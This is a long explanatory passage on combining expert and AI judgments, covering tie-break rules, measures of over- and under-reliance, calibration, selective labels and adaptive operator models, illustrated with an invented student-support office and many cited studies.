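In the ten datasets, between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person. An office can keep this workload manageable by giving the disputed cases to its best adviser. A high-performing tie-breaker improved results by 17 percentage points over ordinary AI advice when the first person was a low performer, and by 5.6 points when the first person was also a high performer. With a low-performing tie-breaker, the procedure did 1 to 3.3 points worse than ordinary AI advice.

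British breast screening gives a better idea of the workload. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, and others arbitrate when the two disagree or, at some centres, whenever either wants to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women, and had pairs of readers arbitrate. The number of arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, but total reading time fell by an estimated 40% because the AI did half of the initial readings. This estimate assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. The final decisions were about as accurate as those made with two human readers.

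These arbitrators saw both the human's and the AI's opinions, so their judgments weren't independent, unlike those in the tie-break procedure. They overruled the AI on 2,307 women whom it had wrongly flagged, but also on 93 women who did have cancer or later developed it. Some of the AI's correct flags were made for the wrong reason, since it had not marked the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location.

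Reviewing a disputed case can be quick. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI used in live screening flagged 1,345 additional cases for human review. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading. The reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews.

If the second expert does see an earlier opinion, it may help to tell them where it came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists another reader's markings on mammograms. The radiologists' odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a colleague. Telling them who had made the first reading raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

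A second adviser who reads only Daniel's file won't know what he said on the phone. The office could show her the evidence from both columns of the comparison screen without the verdicts, so she would know that the case was disputed but not who had recommended what. Nobody seems to have tested this compromise.

A tie-breaker can't catch a mistake that the first adviser and the system share, because it only sees cases on which they disagree. In the worked example, they are both wrong in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cases. In the invented table, they both misjudge 10 of the 200 students, and the panel finds out only at the end of term. The office could look for such mistakes sooner by sending the second adviser a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

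A second AI would be cheaper than a second adviser, but its agreement could be misleading. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people advised by three AIs were more accurate than people advised by one, but five AIs brought no further gain. Strong agreement among the AIs led people to rely on them too much, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. People still made the final decisions in the experiment, so it doesn't show how well another AI would break ties.

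### The party with the better record

The table below applies the four rules to the 50 disputed students. The first row uses the average rates for people who receive advice, and the third uses the average rates for a second person judging alone. For the last row, suppose that 15 of the 20 students whom only the adviser got right had told her about an illness or bereavement, compared with 5 of the 30 whom only the system got right. Under this last rule, the adviser decides for the students who told her about an illness or bereavement, and the system decides for everyone else.

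| Rule | Disputed students judged correctly (of 50) | All students judged correctly (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser decides after seeing the advice | 26 | 166 |
| System prevails | 30 | 170 |
| Second adviser breaks the tie | 31 | 171 |
| Party with the better record on that kind of case prevails | 40 | 180 |

The last rule does best because illness and bereavement neatly predict which judgment was right for the invented students. If they were unrelated to which judgment was right, the rule would do no better than always following the system. It works when the office can identify in advance what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction.

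It is tempting to skip the record and follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this can do worse than following either party alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Calibrated here means that, of all the students given a 90% chance of needing a call, 90% do need one. An invented group of 125 students shows how the rule can fail:

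| Students | Adviser's estimate | System's estimate | Needed a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 15 | 40% | 40% | 10 |

Following whichever party is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone, even when both are calibrated. For example, the expert and the AI might each estimate the chance that each of 125 students needs a call. Each gives 90% to 100 students, of whom 90 need a call, and 40% to the other 25, of whom 10 need one. If each recommends a call when the estimate is above 50%, each is right about 105 students. They disagree about 20 students, none of whom needs a call. In each of these disputes, the party that recommends a call is more confident, because 90% is further from 50% than 40% is. Following the more confident party therefore gets all 20 wrong, and only 95 of the 125 right.

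The theorem covers every fixed rule for turning the parties' probabilities into a decision, including averaging them. Unless the rule effectively always follows the same party, it will do worse than the less accurate party in some situation. The only exception is deferring to a calibrated party who is completely certain. Peng and colleagues say a combination can succeed if the parties' errors are independent or if there is a record of both parties' predictions alongside the outcomes. With that record, this office would see that the less confident party is right when the two disagree, and could judge 115 students correctly. The operator model should estimate which party is more reliable in a particular case.

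### When one mistake costs more than the other

The comparison so far has counted every mistake equally. If the worst mistake is to follow a wrong recommendation from the AI, leaving the first expert in charge is better on average, because people kept their correct answer in 80% of such disputes, while a second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. If the worst mistake is to ignore a correct warning from the AI, a second expert is safer, because a second person agreed with the AI in 71% of those disputes, while people who received its advice adopted it in 34%. Always following the AI would mean acting on all of its correct warnings and all of its false alarms, so it suits cases where a false alarm does little harm and is easy to reverse.

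The office can also choose a rule that accepts more of one kind of mistake to avoid the other. Campagner and colleagues describe "diagnostic alertness", where one positive verdict is enough, and "diagnostic skepticism", where both verdicts must be positive. Alertness makes sense when the worse mistake would be to miss a cancer, and skepticism when it would be to perform a risky operation that the patient may not need.

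Recalling every patient flagged by either the expert or the AI can catch more cancers but cause many more false alarms. If the screening centres in Warren and colleagues' study had recalled every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI, they would have caught 65.4% of the cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, compared with 49.2% under arbitration. They would also have recalled 11.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 3.2%. That is about 117 more cancers caught and 3,900 more false alarms, or 33 false alarms for each additional cancer.

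Berger and colleagues point out that the AI usually produces a probability, so an institution can adjust a tie-break procedure by choosing the cut-off at which that probability counts as a "yes". At the lowest cut-off, the AI's output is always a yes, so one person's yes is enough, while at the highest it is always a no and both people must say yes.

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) based an AI's decisions on how bad each possible mistake would be. They studied American kidneys that are hard to place and may go to waste while an organ procurement organization works down the waiting list. Offering such a kidney out of sequence could save it, but is unfair to the patients who are bypassed. The researchers counted an unnecessary bypass as half as bad as continuing to offer a hard-to-place kidney in list order. With that weighting, a kidney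 should be offered in list order if the chance that a patient accepts it within the first 100 offers is at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. Their system decides only when the whole margin of error around its estimate is on one side of that threshold. On past data, it decided 93.5% of cases and deferred the rest to a more complex model in place of a human reviewer.

The same reasoning can settle Daniel's case. Suppose the office considers a missed call four times as bad as an unnecessary one. It should then call any student with at least a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of needing it. Suppose also that in 20 past disputes the system recommended a call and an adviser who had recently spoken to the student did not, and that the panel sided with the system in 8. The office should call Daniel, because 8 out of 20 is 40% and the whole 95% interval, from about 22% to 61%, is above the threshold. A rule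 that follows the more reliable party would leave him alone, because the panel sided with the advisers in the other 12 disputes.

It also shouldn't ask a second adviser, who might take longer to read Daniel's file than the first would take to ring him. The second adviser's time is better spent on decisions where a mistake either way would be serious, such as whether to advise a student to take a year out.

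## How can paired judgments show whether trust is calibrated?

Ringing Daniel settles what to do about him, but not whether his adviser should trust the system more. One case can't answer that, because even a sensible person sometimes follows advice that turns out to be wrong. The office needs to know, across many cases, what she thought before she saw the recommendation, what she decided afterwards and whether she or the system was right.

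### What to record for each student

An invented record for Daniel might look like this:

| Entry | Daniel | What it lets the office work out |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | No call; 30% risk | Whether the recommendation changed her mind |
| Confidence in that verdict | 70% sure | Whether she gives way mainly when she is unsure |
| Recommendation | Call; 52% risk; software version 3 | Whether a change in the results followed a change in the software |
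| Final decision | Call | Whether she followed the system |
| Action | Rang him on 2 December | Whether a call could have affected the outcome |
| Later outcome | Still enrolled in June; panel rules that he needed the call | Who was right |

Her confidence in her verdict is separate from Daniel's risk of leaving. She thinks he has a 30% chance of leaving and a 70% chance of not needing a call. If 70% of the verdicts she gives with 70% confidence are right, her confidence is well calibrated at that level, and the office can check whether she defers to the system when it is likely to do better.

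### Four outcomes and two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned records like these into a measure of reliance. They leave out cases where the person's first judgment matches the AI's advice, since they can't show reliance. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one party is right in each remaining case.

Suppose another adviser and the system judge 200 students. Both are right about 120, only the adviser is right about 30, only the system is right about 40, and both are wrong about 10. After seeing the recommendations, she deals with the 70 disagreements like this:

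| First judgment | Recommendation | Final decision | Outcome | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the system | Correct reliance on the AI | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Correct self-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the system | Incorrect reliance on the AI (overreliance) | 6 |

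*Relative AI reliance* is the share of correct advice that she accepts when her first judgment was wrong, here 20 / (20 + 20) = 50%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that she rejects when her first judgment was right, here 24 / (24 + 6) = 80%. Her final decisions are right for 120 + 20 + 24 = 164 students, or 82%, compared with 75% for her first judgments and 80% for the system.

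An older way of counting includes the students on whom she and the system initially agreed, and it would mislead the office about her. Her final answer matched the system's for 140 of its 160 correct recommendations and 16 of its 40 wrong ones. This makes overreliance look like her main fault, at 40%, compared with 12.5% for underreliance. But she had already reached 120 of those 140 correct answers and 10 of those 16 wrong ones herself. When the system contradicted her initial judgment, she rejected correct recommendations 20 times and accepted wrong ones six times.

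The office needs both ratios, because someone who always follows the system scores 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A single score could have hidden that drop in self-reliance. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, a combined score rose although people got no better at catching the AI's errors.

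### Calibration for each kind of student

As averages, the 50% and 80% can hide poor calibration. Suppose the 70 disagreements divide like this:

| | Full-time students | Part-time students |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 40 | 30 |
| System right | 32 (80%) | 8 (27%) |
| Adviser followed the system | 15 (38%) | 11 (37%) |

She follows the system equally often for both groups, although it is three times as likely to be right about the full-time students. Her trust appears too low for full-time students and too high for part-time ones. If she had always followed it for full-time students and never for part-time ones, she would have been right in 54 of the disagreements instead of 44, and her overall accuracy would have risen to 87%.

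Her behaviour is only indirect evidence of her trust, so the office could also ask her, "When you and the system disagree about ten part-time students, how many will it get right?" It can then compare her answer with the true figure out of ten, based on the panel's rulings. If she says three but still follows the system for most part-time students, she is probably doing so for a reason other than trust, such as lack of time.

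These comparisons need a lot of data. With a standard 95% interval, 20 out of 40 is compatible with a true ratio from about 35% to 65%, and 24 out of 30 with one from about 63% to 90%. Splitting the data by kind of student makes the ranges wider. One adviser may need several terms to produce enough disagreements, and a software update can make the earlier disagreements a poor guide to the current version. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people tried to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart with help from two versions of an AI. They calibrated their reliance less well with the version whose training data contained too many dengue cases.

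The ratios also classify each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements about full-time students, following it in all of them is reasonable, but the ratios will count a fifth of those decisions as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* therefore separates losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases.

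The adviser followed the system 26 times. If all 26 had been among its 40 correct recommendations, she would have been right in 26 + 30 = 56 disagreements. If she had followed all 40 and no others, she would have been right in all 70. She was actually right in 44, so she lost 14 correct decisions by following the system too rarely and 12 by following it for the wrong students. These are upper limits on what she could gain, because nobody can know exactly which recommendations are correct.

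The framework's reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows why the distinction is useful. People answering law-school admission questions followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions hurt it much more, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

### Agreement is a poor stand-in for accuracy

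An office can count how often an adviser and the system agree the same day, without waiting for a panel, but agreement can be high by chance. If each independently recommends a call for a random 5% of students, both recommend a call for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of students and neither does for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they agree about 90.5% of the time. Measures such as *Cohen's kappa*, which would be zero here, correct for chance agreement. Even a high kappa wouldn't show whether the two share knowledge or mistakes.

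Agreement can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to release people after arrest or require cash bail. The judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random. Decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of those cases and 69.9% of the others, but were no more accurate when the judge saw it.

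Low agreement can make a good system look bad. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to identify objects in blurred photographs with help from an AI that was right 85% of the time. The freelancers' first answers were right about 55% of the time, and working alone, none of them was as accurate as the AI. Someone who scored the AI against those first answers would have concluded that it was right 53% of the time.

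The student-support office would make the same mistake if it graded the system against the adviser's judgments. The system would score 65%, because the 40 students whom only the system judged correctly would count as its errors, while the 10 shared mistakes would count as successes. A perfect system would score 75%, which is the adviser's accuracy, and only a system that repeated all her mistakes could score 100%. This kind of grading understates an AI's accuracy more as the AI's lead over the expert grows.

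The panel exists to avoid this problem, but its members are experts too and may side with a colleague. They should therefore see the student's file and anything learned later, but not who recommended what. If they also rule separately before discussing the case, the office can see how often they disagree.

An adviser can make a good decision to call a student who, as the panel correctly rules, didn't need it. Suppose the office calls anyone with at least a 20% chance of needing a call. About four in five students at that threshold won't need one, even if the adviser follows the rule every time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that people had enough information to learn the true probabilities. The panel could rule separately on whether the student needed a call and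 whether calling was reasonable given what the adviser knew at the time.

### When a call changes the outcome

Calls that keep students enrolled also make the system's predictions hard to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in American school districts that predict which pupils won't graduate and then help them.

Suppose the system estimates that 100 students each have a 60% risk of dropping out, and 60 of them would leave without help. The advisers call all 100 and persuade half of the 60 to stay. Only 30 leave, so the system's estimates look twice as high as they should be, although they were right. If the office retrains the software on these results, it will estimate a 30% risk for similar students. This is below the 40% threshold for a call, so it will stop recommending the calls that kept students enrolled. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative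 Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) warns about this bias in retraining and discusses models that predict the risk people would face if the system were not in use.

One way to estimate the effect of a call is to match students who got help with similar students who didn't. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) used this method at a large university whose support team uses daily AI estimates of each student's chance of completing their qualification. The researchers matched 1,859 supported students to others by background, past performance and the AI's estimate at a comparable date. Matching the dates matters because students must still be enrolled to receive help, which can make the helped group look more persistent than it was.

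The supported students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades, but the evidence that they finished sooner was weak. Matching can't account for things the university didn't record, such as motivation or trouble at home, but random assignment can. Susnjak and colleagues describe a rare large randomized trial by Herodotou and colleagues. Students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing were randomly chosen to receive a motivational contact, and more of those contacted stayed.

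### When the office can't see the outcome

Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a detained one would have. Liu and colleagues point out that this problem arises wherever institutions screen people in or out. In the student-support office, an adviser may learn of a bereavement only by phoning the student. If nobody phones, the panel may wrongly rule that the student was fine.

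Using only the cases whose outcomes are visible can make a system worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which every case the model accepts turns out well. Those cases contain no evidence against the model, so fitting it to them pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the judges' accuracy with and without the tool even though they couldn't measure either one. An office could use the same method by randomly hiding the recommendation for some students. Here is an invented example with 1,000 students in each group:

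| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Students not called | 800 | 780 |
| Not called, and left | 60 | 45 |
| Not called, and stayed | 740 | 735 |

Advisers make a mistake when they don't call a student who drops out, or call one who would have stayed anyway. The number of students in each group who would stay without a call, *S*, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. When advisers don't see the recommendation, they call *S* − 740 students unnecessarily and miss 60 who drop out, which makes *S* − 680 mistakes. When they see it, they make (*S* − 735) + 45 = *S* − 690. They therefore make 10 fewer mistakes per 1,000 students when they see the recommendation, whatever *S* is, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

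The method works only if the recommendation affects students solely through the adviser's decision. If she tells Daniel that the software has flagged him, that alone might change what he does. The method also gives only upper and lower limits on how well the AI would do by itself. In the bail trial, those limits were narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

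If the office assigns students to advisers at random, it can also learn from differences in how often advisers call. An adviser who calls 5% of students skips many whom a colleague who calls 20% would have called, so the office can see how such students fare without help. Courts provide similar evidence when chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a stricter or more lenient judge.

Where no comparison is available, the office can still calculate the best and worst cases. If it has reliable outcomes for 160 of 200 students and the system was right about 130 of them, the system's accuracy across all 200 is between 65% (130/200) and 85% (170/200), depending on how many of the 40 students without reliable outcomes it was right about. Getting a single figure requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one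 by assuming, among other things, that recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing. That assumption is hard to believe when advisers act on things students tell them over the phone.

Experts can also estimate what would have happened. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients whose hearts had stopped. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or another medical crisis had intervened, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive had treatment continued.

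A model trained using the simplest alternative, counting all those patients as people who couldn't have recovered, would largely learn to predict when doctors give up. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as informed guesses and report results for these patients separately. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different estimates for the others. When Shen and colleagues made their own model match the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes.

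An office could likewise ask its panel to estimate whether each student who was called would have left without the call, and keep these estimates separate from the observed outcomes. A high score against the panel's estimates would still only measure how well the system agreed with experts, so it couldn't show that the system was better than they were.

### What researchers measure

Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older count that includes cases of agreement, and ten used the relative ratios. The other two examined every combination of first judgment, advice and final decision to see whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful. Sixteen of the 22 also reported the accuracy of final decisions, but accuracy doesn't show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

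Raees and Papangelis found thirteen studies that measured overreliance but only eight that measured underreliance. An institution considering a handover needs to know about both, because if experts keep rejecting good advice, that is a reason to give the AI more authority. They also found little research on how reliance changes with experience, though a handover can last for months or years.

They conclude that ratings of trust can't replace measures of behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and half of them saw the words that had most influenced the AI. That half had a relative AI reliance of 38.9%, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The two groups had about the same relative self-reliance and gave similar ratings of trust (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), so a survey of trust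 alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI works somewhat better, but in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Ratings are still worth collecting alongside the record, because an adviser who reports little trust but follows every recommendation may be short of time and need fewer students rather than more training.

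### When advisers know who is watching

Advisers may behave differently if they know a manager can see how often they change their minds. Almog tested this with the freelancers who identified blurred photographs. They chose an answer, saw the AI's, and could switch if the two differed. A human-resources specialist would then score them to help decide who got more work at double the pay. The specialist would see every freelancer's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

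Workers in the private group switched on 30.5% of all photographs, compared with 26.2% for those whose switching was visible. Visibility also lowered final accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. It didn't make workers more selective about when to follow the AI. Almog would have got about the same results by cancelling some of the private group's switches at random.

All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task, again with the AI's help. Some whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their good track records, but this made no difference. Their fears were reasonable, because when Almog later paid workers to pick out accurate colleagues, they marked people down slightly more for three switches to the AI than for one wrong answer.

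Almog explains the loss of accuracy with a simple model. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker who is 80% sure of a different answer should switch. But if the disapproval she expects from the evaluator matters as much to her as a 10-point drop in accuracy, she will switch only when she is less than 75% sure, so she will keep some answers she should have given up. The model also predicts lower accuracy when evaluators reward workers for using AI, because workers then accept advice they have good reason to reject.

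The student-support office records the same kind of switches that those workers wanted to hide. The experiment is a reason to keep individual switching rates out of performance reviews, but not to stop recording them, since Almog logged the private group's switches too. Each adviser could see her own ratios while managers saw only totals for each kind of student, though nobody seems to have tested this arrangement. If managers can see individual rates, a low relative AI reliance might mean that an adviser distrusts the system, or only that she doesn't want to look dependent on it. The office should find out which before using the ratios to decide how much authority the system gets.

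## Should the system also model the operator?

Software could use the record of an adviser's first judgments and final decisions to change what she sees on her next case. This requires an operator model, which estimates her skill, her current trust in the AI, or both. The software can then adjust how much evidence it shows, when it warns her, and whether it shows the recommendation before her own judgment, after it, or not at all.

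People at work seem to want systems that adapt to the operator. Participants in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, asked for different support depending on whether they were checking an expert judgment, reasoning through uncertainty or learning how to decide. Research on reliance has mostly not taken such differences into account. Raees and Papangelis found that studies often fail to relate their measures to people's skill or the difficulty of the task.

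### An adviser who is right to disagree

Suppose an adviser has judged 40 students before seeing the system's recommendations, and the panel has ruled on all of them:

| | Part-time students (20) | Full-time students (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 18 | 15 |
| System right | 12 | 19 |

The adviser now opens the file of Amira, a part-time student who has stopped logging in. The system recommends a call. The adviser has seen many part-time students go quiet during a busy month at work and come back, so she decides not to call. When her judgment about a part-time student has differed from the system's recommendation, she has usually overruled the system.

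The operator is usually right about part-time students, and the system often isn't. A model that tracked only her trust would show that she keeps rejecting advice, and the obvious response would be to give her more reasons to accept it. A model of her skill would instead support letting her judge first and warning her about the system's record. Acting on an estimate of her trust is therefore risky without an estimate of who is more likely to be right.

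### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated a person's chance of being right on each case and compared it with the AI's. They couldn't simply ask people how sure they were, because in a small study of theirs, self-reported confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Their method had four steps:

1. The person judged, without help, whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year.
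2. Software fitted a decision tree to those answers and turned it into if-then rules about age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours.
3. The person edited the rules until they matched how they thought they decided.
4. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar people in the AI's training data, whose incomes it knew, and worked out how often the rules would have given the right answer.

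Closer cases counted for more. A past case at distance *d* from the new one has a weight *w* = 2/(2 + *d*). Its score is *w* if the rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't, plus (1 − *w*) × 0.5, which treats the remaining weight as a coin toss. The estimate is the average score over the ten cases. Suppose the adviser's rules would be right about nine of ten students like Amira, all at a distance of 0.5. Each weight is then 0.8, and the adviser's estimated chance of being right about Amira is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10, or 82%.

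In a test with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 80.7% of their later decisions. In cases that only the person or only the AI got right, Ma and colleagues' method picked the correct one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a simpler rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants, all laypeople, and an AI that was right 70% of the time. In three of the five groups, the software used its estimates to adapt the screen.

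| What the participant saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Recommendation and the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation, with both parties' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Recommendation first if the AI seemed stronger; own judgment first if the person did | 76.7% |
| An explanation every time, but the recommendation only if the AI seemed stronger | 75.4% |

Changing the order worked best and was the only adaptation with a statistically clear advantage over showing the AI's confidence, but it gained only about one extra correct answer in 20. The gain came from cases where the AI was wrong, since people agreed with its correct advice about as often as before. When the AI was unsure but right, people who had recommendations hidden did worse than those who always saw the AI's advice and confidence, perhaps because the first group had got used to deciding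 without it.

For Amira's adviser, the method has two weaknesses. Rules about grades and logins leave out what students tell her on the phone, and those calls may be why she is so good with part-time students. The office would do better to count how often her first judgments about similar students were right. The comparison also assumes that the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, which Ma and colleagues ensured by choosing suitable cases. If the system reports 90% confidence about part-time students but is right for only 60% of them, the comparison will favour the AI even when the adviser is more likely to be right.

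### Treating trust as a hidden state

An operator's trust in an adviser can change from one case to the next, and nobody can observe it directly. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, estimated it from behaviour and varied the display to steer it. Their online participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. Searching a building in light armour took three seconds, but meeting a gunman while wearing it added 20 seconds. Heavy armour avoided that penalty, but each search took seven seconds.

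The robot could show only its recommendation (low transparency), add a bar for the level of danger it had detected (medium), or also add seven thermal images that people could check themselves (high). The researchers used data from 196 people to fit a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a model of a situation whose true state is hidden and changes over time. Here the hidden state was the person's trust and workload, each either high or low.

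At each building, the software predicts how the person's trust and workload will change in response to the robot's last success or failure, its new recommendation and the display. It then updates the prediction based on what the person does, treating agreement as a sign of trust and a slow response as a sign of workload. Finally, it chooses the display with the best expected balance of good decisions and speed.

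The update for trust follows Bayes' rule. The model gives a new participant an 87% chance of being in the high-trust state, in which people agree with the robot about 98% of the time. In the low-trust state, they disagree more than 99% of the time. If we ignore changes in trust between decisions, one disagreement reduces the probability of high trust to

(0.871 × 0.021) / (0.871 × 0.021 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13.

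So a single disagreement lowers the model's estimate of trust from 87% to 13%. This estimate is almost the same thing as reliance, and it doesn't distinguish a suspicious operator from one who has noticed a mistake. The model would classify the adviser as distrusting the system as soon as she overruled it about Amira.

When the researchers tested the adaptive displays on new participants, the results fell between those of fixed low and fixed high transparency. Always showing the thermal images produced the best decisions but took longer. A designer could shift the adaptive display towards accuracy or speed by changing the weight given to each, but it didn't beat the fixed displays on both at once. An office that cares mainly about correct decisions could show the evidence every time.

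In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose written cases, with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

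The researchers then adapted the display to the last rating. When the rating was 4 or below, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance by 10–23% when trust was high. Showing supporting reasons all the time made the doctors' decisions worse. These comparisons probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because the explanations also affected later trust, so the groups may have reached "low trust" on different problems and for different reasons.

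Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's interactions alone, but couldn't reliably tell when it was very low or very high. An office that wants to know how much an adviser trusts the system about part-time students should probably ask her now and then. Even an honest low rating wouldn't justify showing her reasons that support the system's recommendation in Amira's case, because she has good grounds for her low trust.

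### Learning from outcomes when to rely on the AI

A third approach indicates whose opinion to follow without needing to estimate trust. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, did this with *contextual bandits*, which are algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results which option works best in which circumstances.

For each case, the algorithm receives the facts, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the decision they are leaning towards. It estimates the best answer and marks an opinion as one to trust if it matches that estimate. One version adds a bonus to options it has little data on, so that it doesn't settle too early on one that happened to do well at first. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm updates its estimates. The researchers measure miscalibration as the reward the team lost by not choosing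 the best answer every time.

They tested the idea on data from three earlier studies. In one, 21 endoscopists had diagnosed bowel growths from videos. Judging by the scores, the endoscopists were right 84.7% of the time with the AI's help, the AI alone was right 86.6% of the time, and the best bandit reached 95.6%. The bandit's accuracy may be partly due to repeated growths, because the data contained about 17 diagnoses of each growth and the bandit was given the correct answer after each one.

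Accuracy also depended heavily on the algorithm. In one set of yes-or-no predictions about speed dating, one bandit was right 94% of the time and another only 40%, worse than chance. The less accurate one was the best of the three on another dataset. Nobody saw the bandits' advice while making a decision, so the study can't show whether people would follow it.

The student-support office also lacks the quick, accurate feedback that the method needs most. The panel rules at the end of term, after the adviser has dealt with hundreds of students. The office could still train a bandit on last year's paired judgments, and the bandit might learn to favour the adviser's judgment on part-time students. But a table of past disagreements would show the same thing, and the adviser could check it.

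A bandit algorithm can also learn what kind of help suits each person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and Chen, 2023) describes a tool that starts with no information about someone and learns which form of support, if any, to offer on each case. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this assumes people will keep responding to the same support in the same way, although each experience with it changes their trust. Swaroop and colleagues, however, found that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout their study and that personality tests barely predicted it. These findings favour learning about people as they work, but a single study session is weak evidence of how people would behave over a year in a student-support office.

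### How thresholds and baselines shape the diagnosis

An operator model often produces a label such as "over-trust", which depends on choices the operator never sees. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that labels its user at every step, and they reported openly how it went wrong. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps.

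CRiDiT keeps two numbers between 0 and 1. The estimate of human trust, *H*, starts from a questionnaire and then depends mostly on whether the person accepts each answer, and less on their ratings. The estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, *M*, changes when a hidden observer records that an answer is better or worse than expected. The software calculates the gap, Δ = *H* − *M*, and compares it with a threshold, *τ*. It labels the person as over-trusting if Δ is above *τ*, under-trusting if Δ is below −*τ*, and well-calibrated otherwise.

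All 15 sessions began in under-trust, before any participant had asked the chatbot anything. The researchers had set the starting value of *M* at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge. The questionnaires gave starting values of *H* between 0.540 and 0.746, so even the most trusting participant was 0.179 below *M*. If *M* had started at 0.70, the average participant, at 0.658, would have counted as well-calibrated with the same questionnaire answers.

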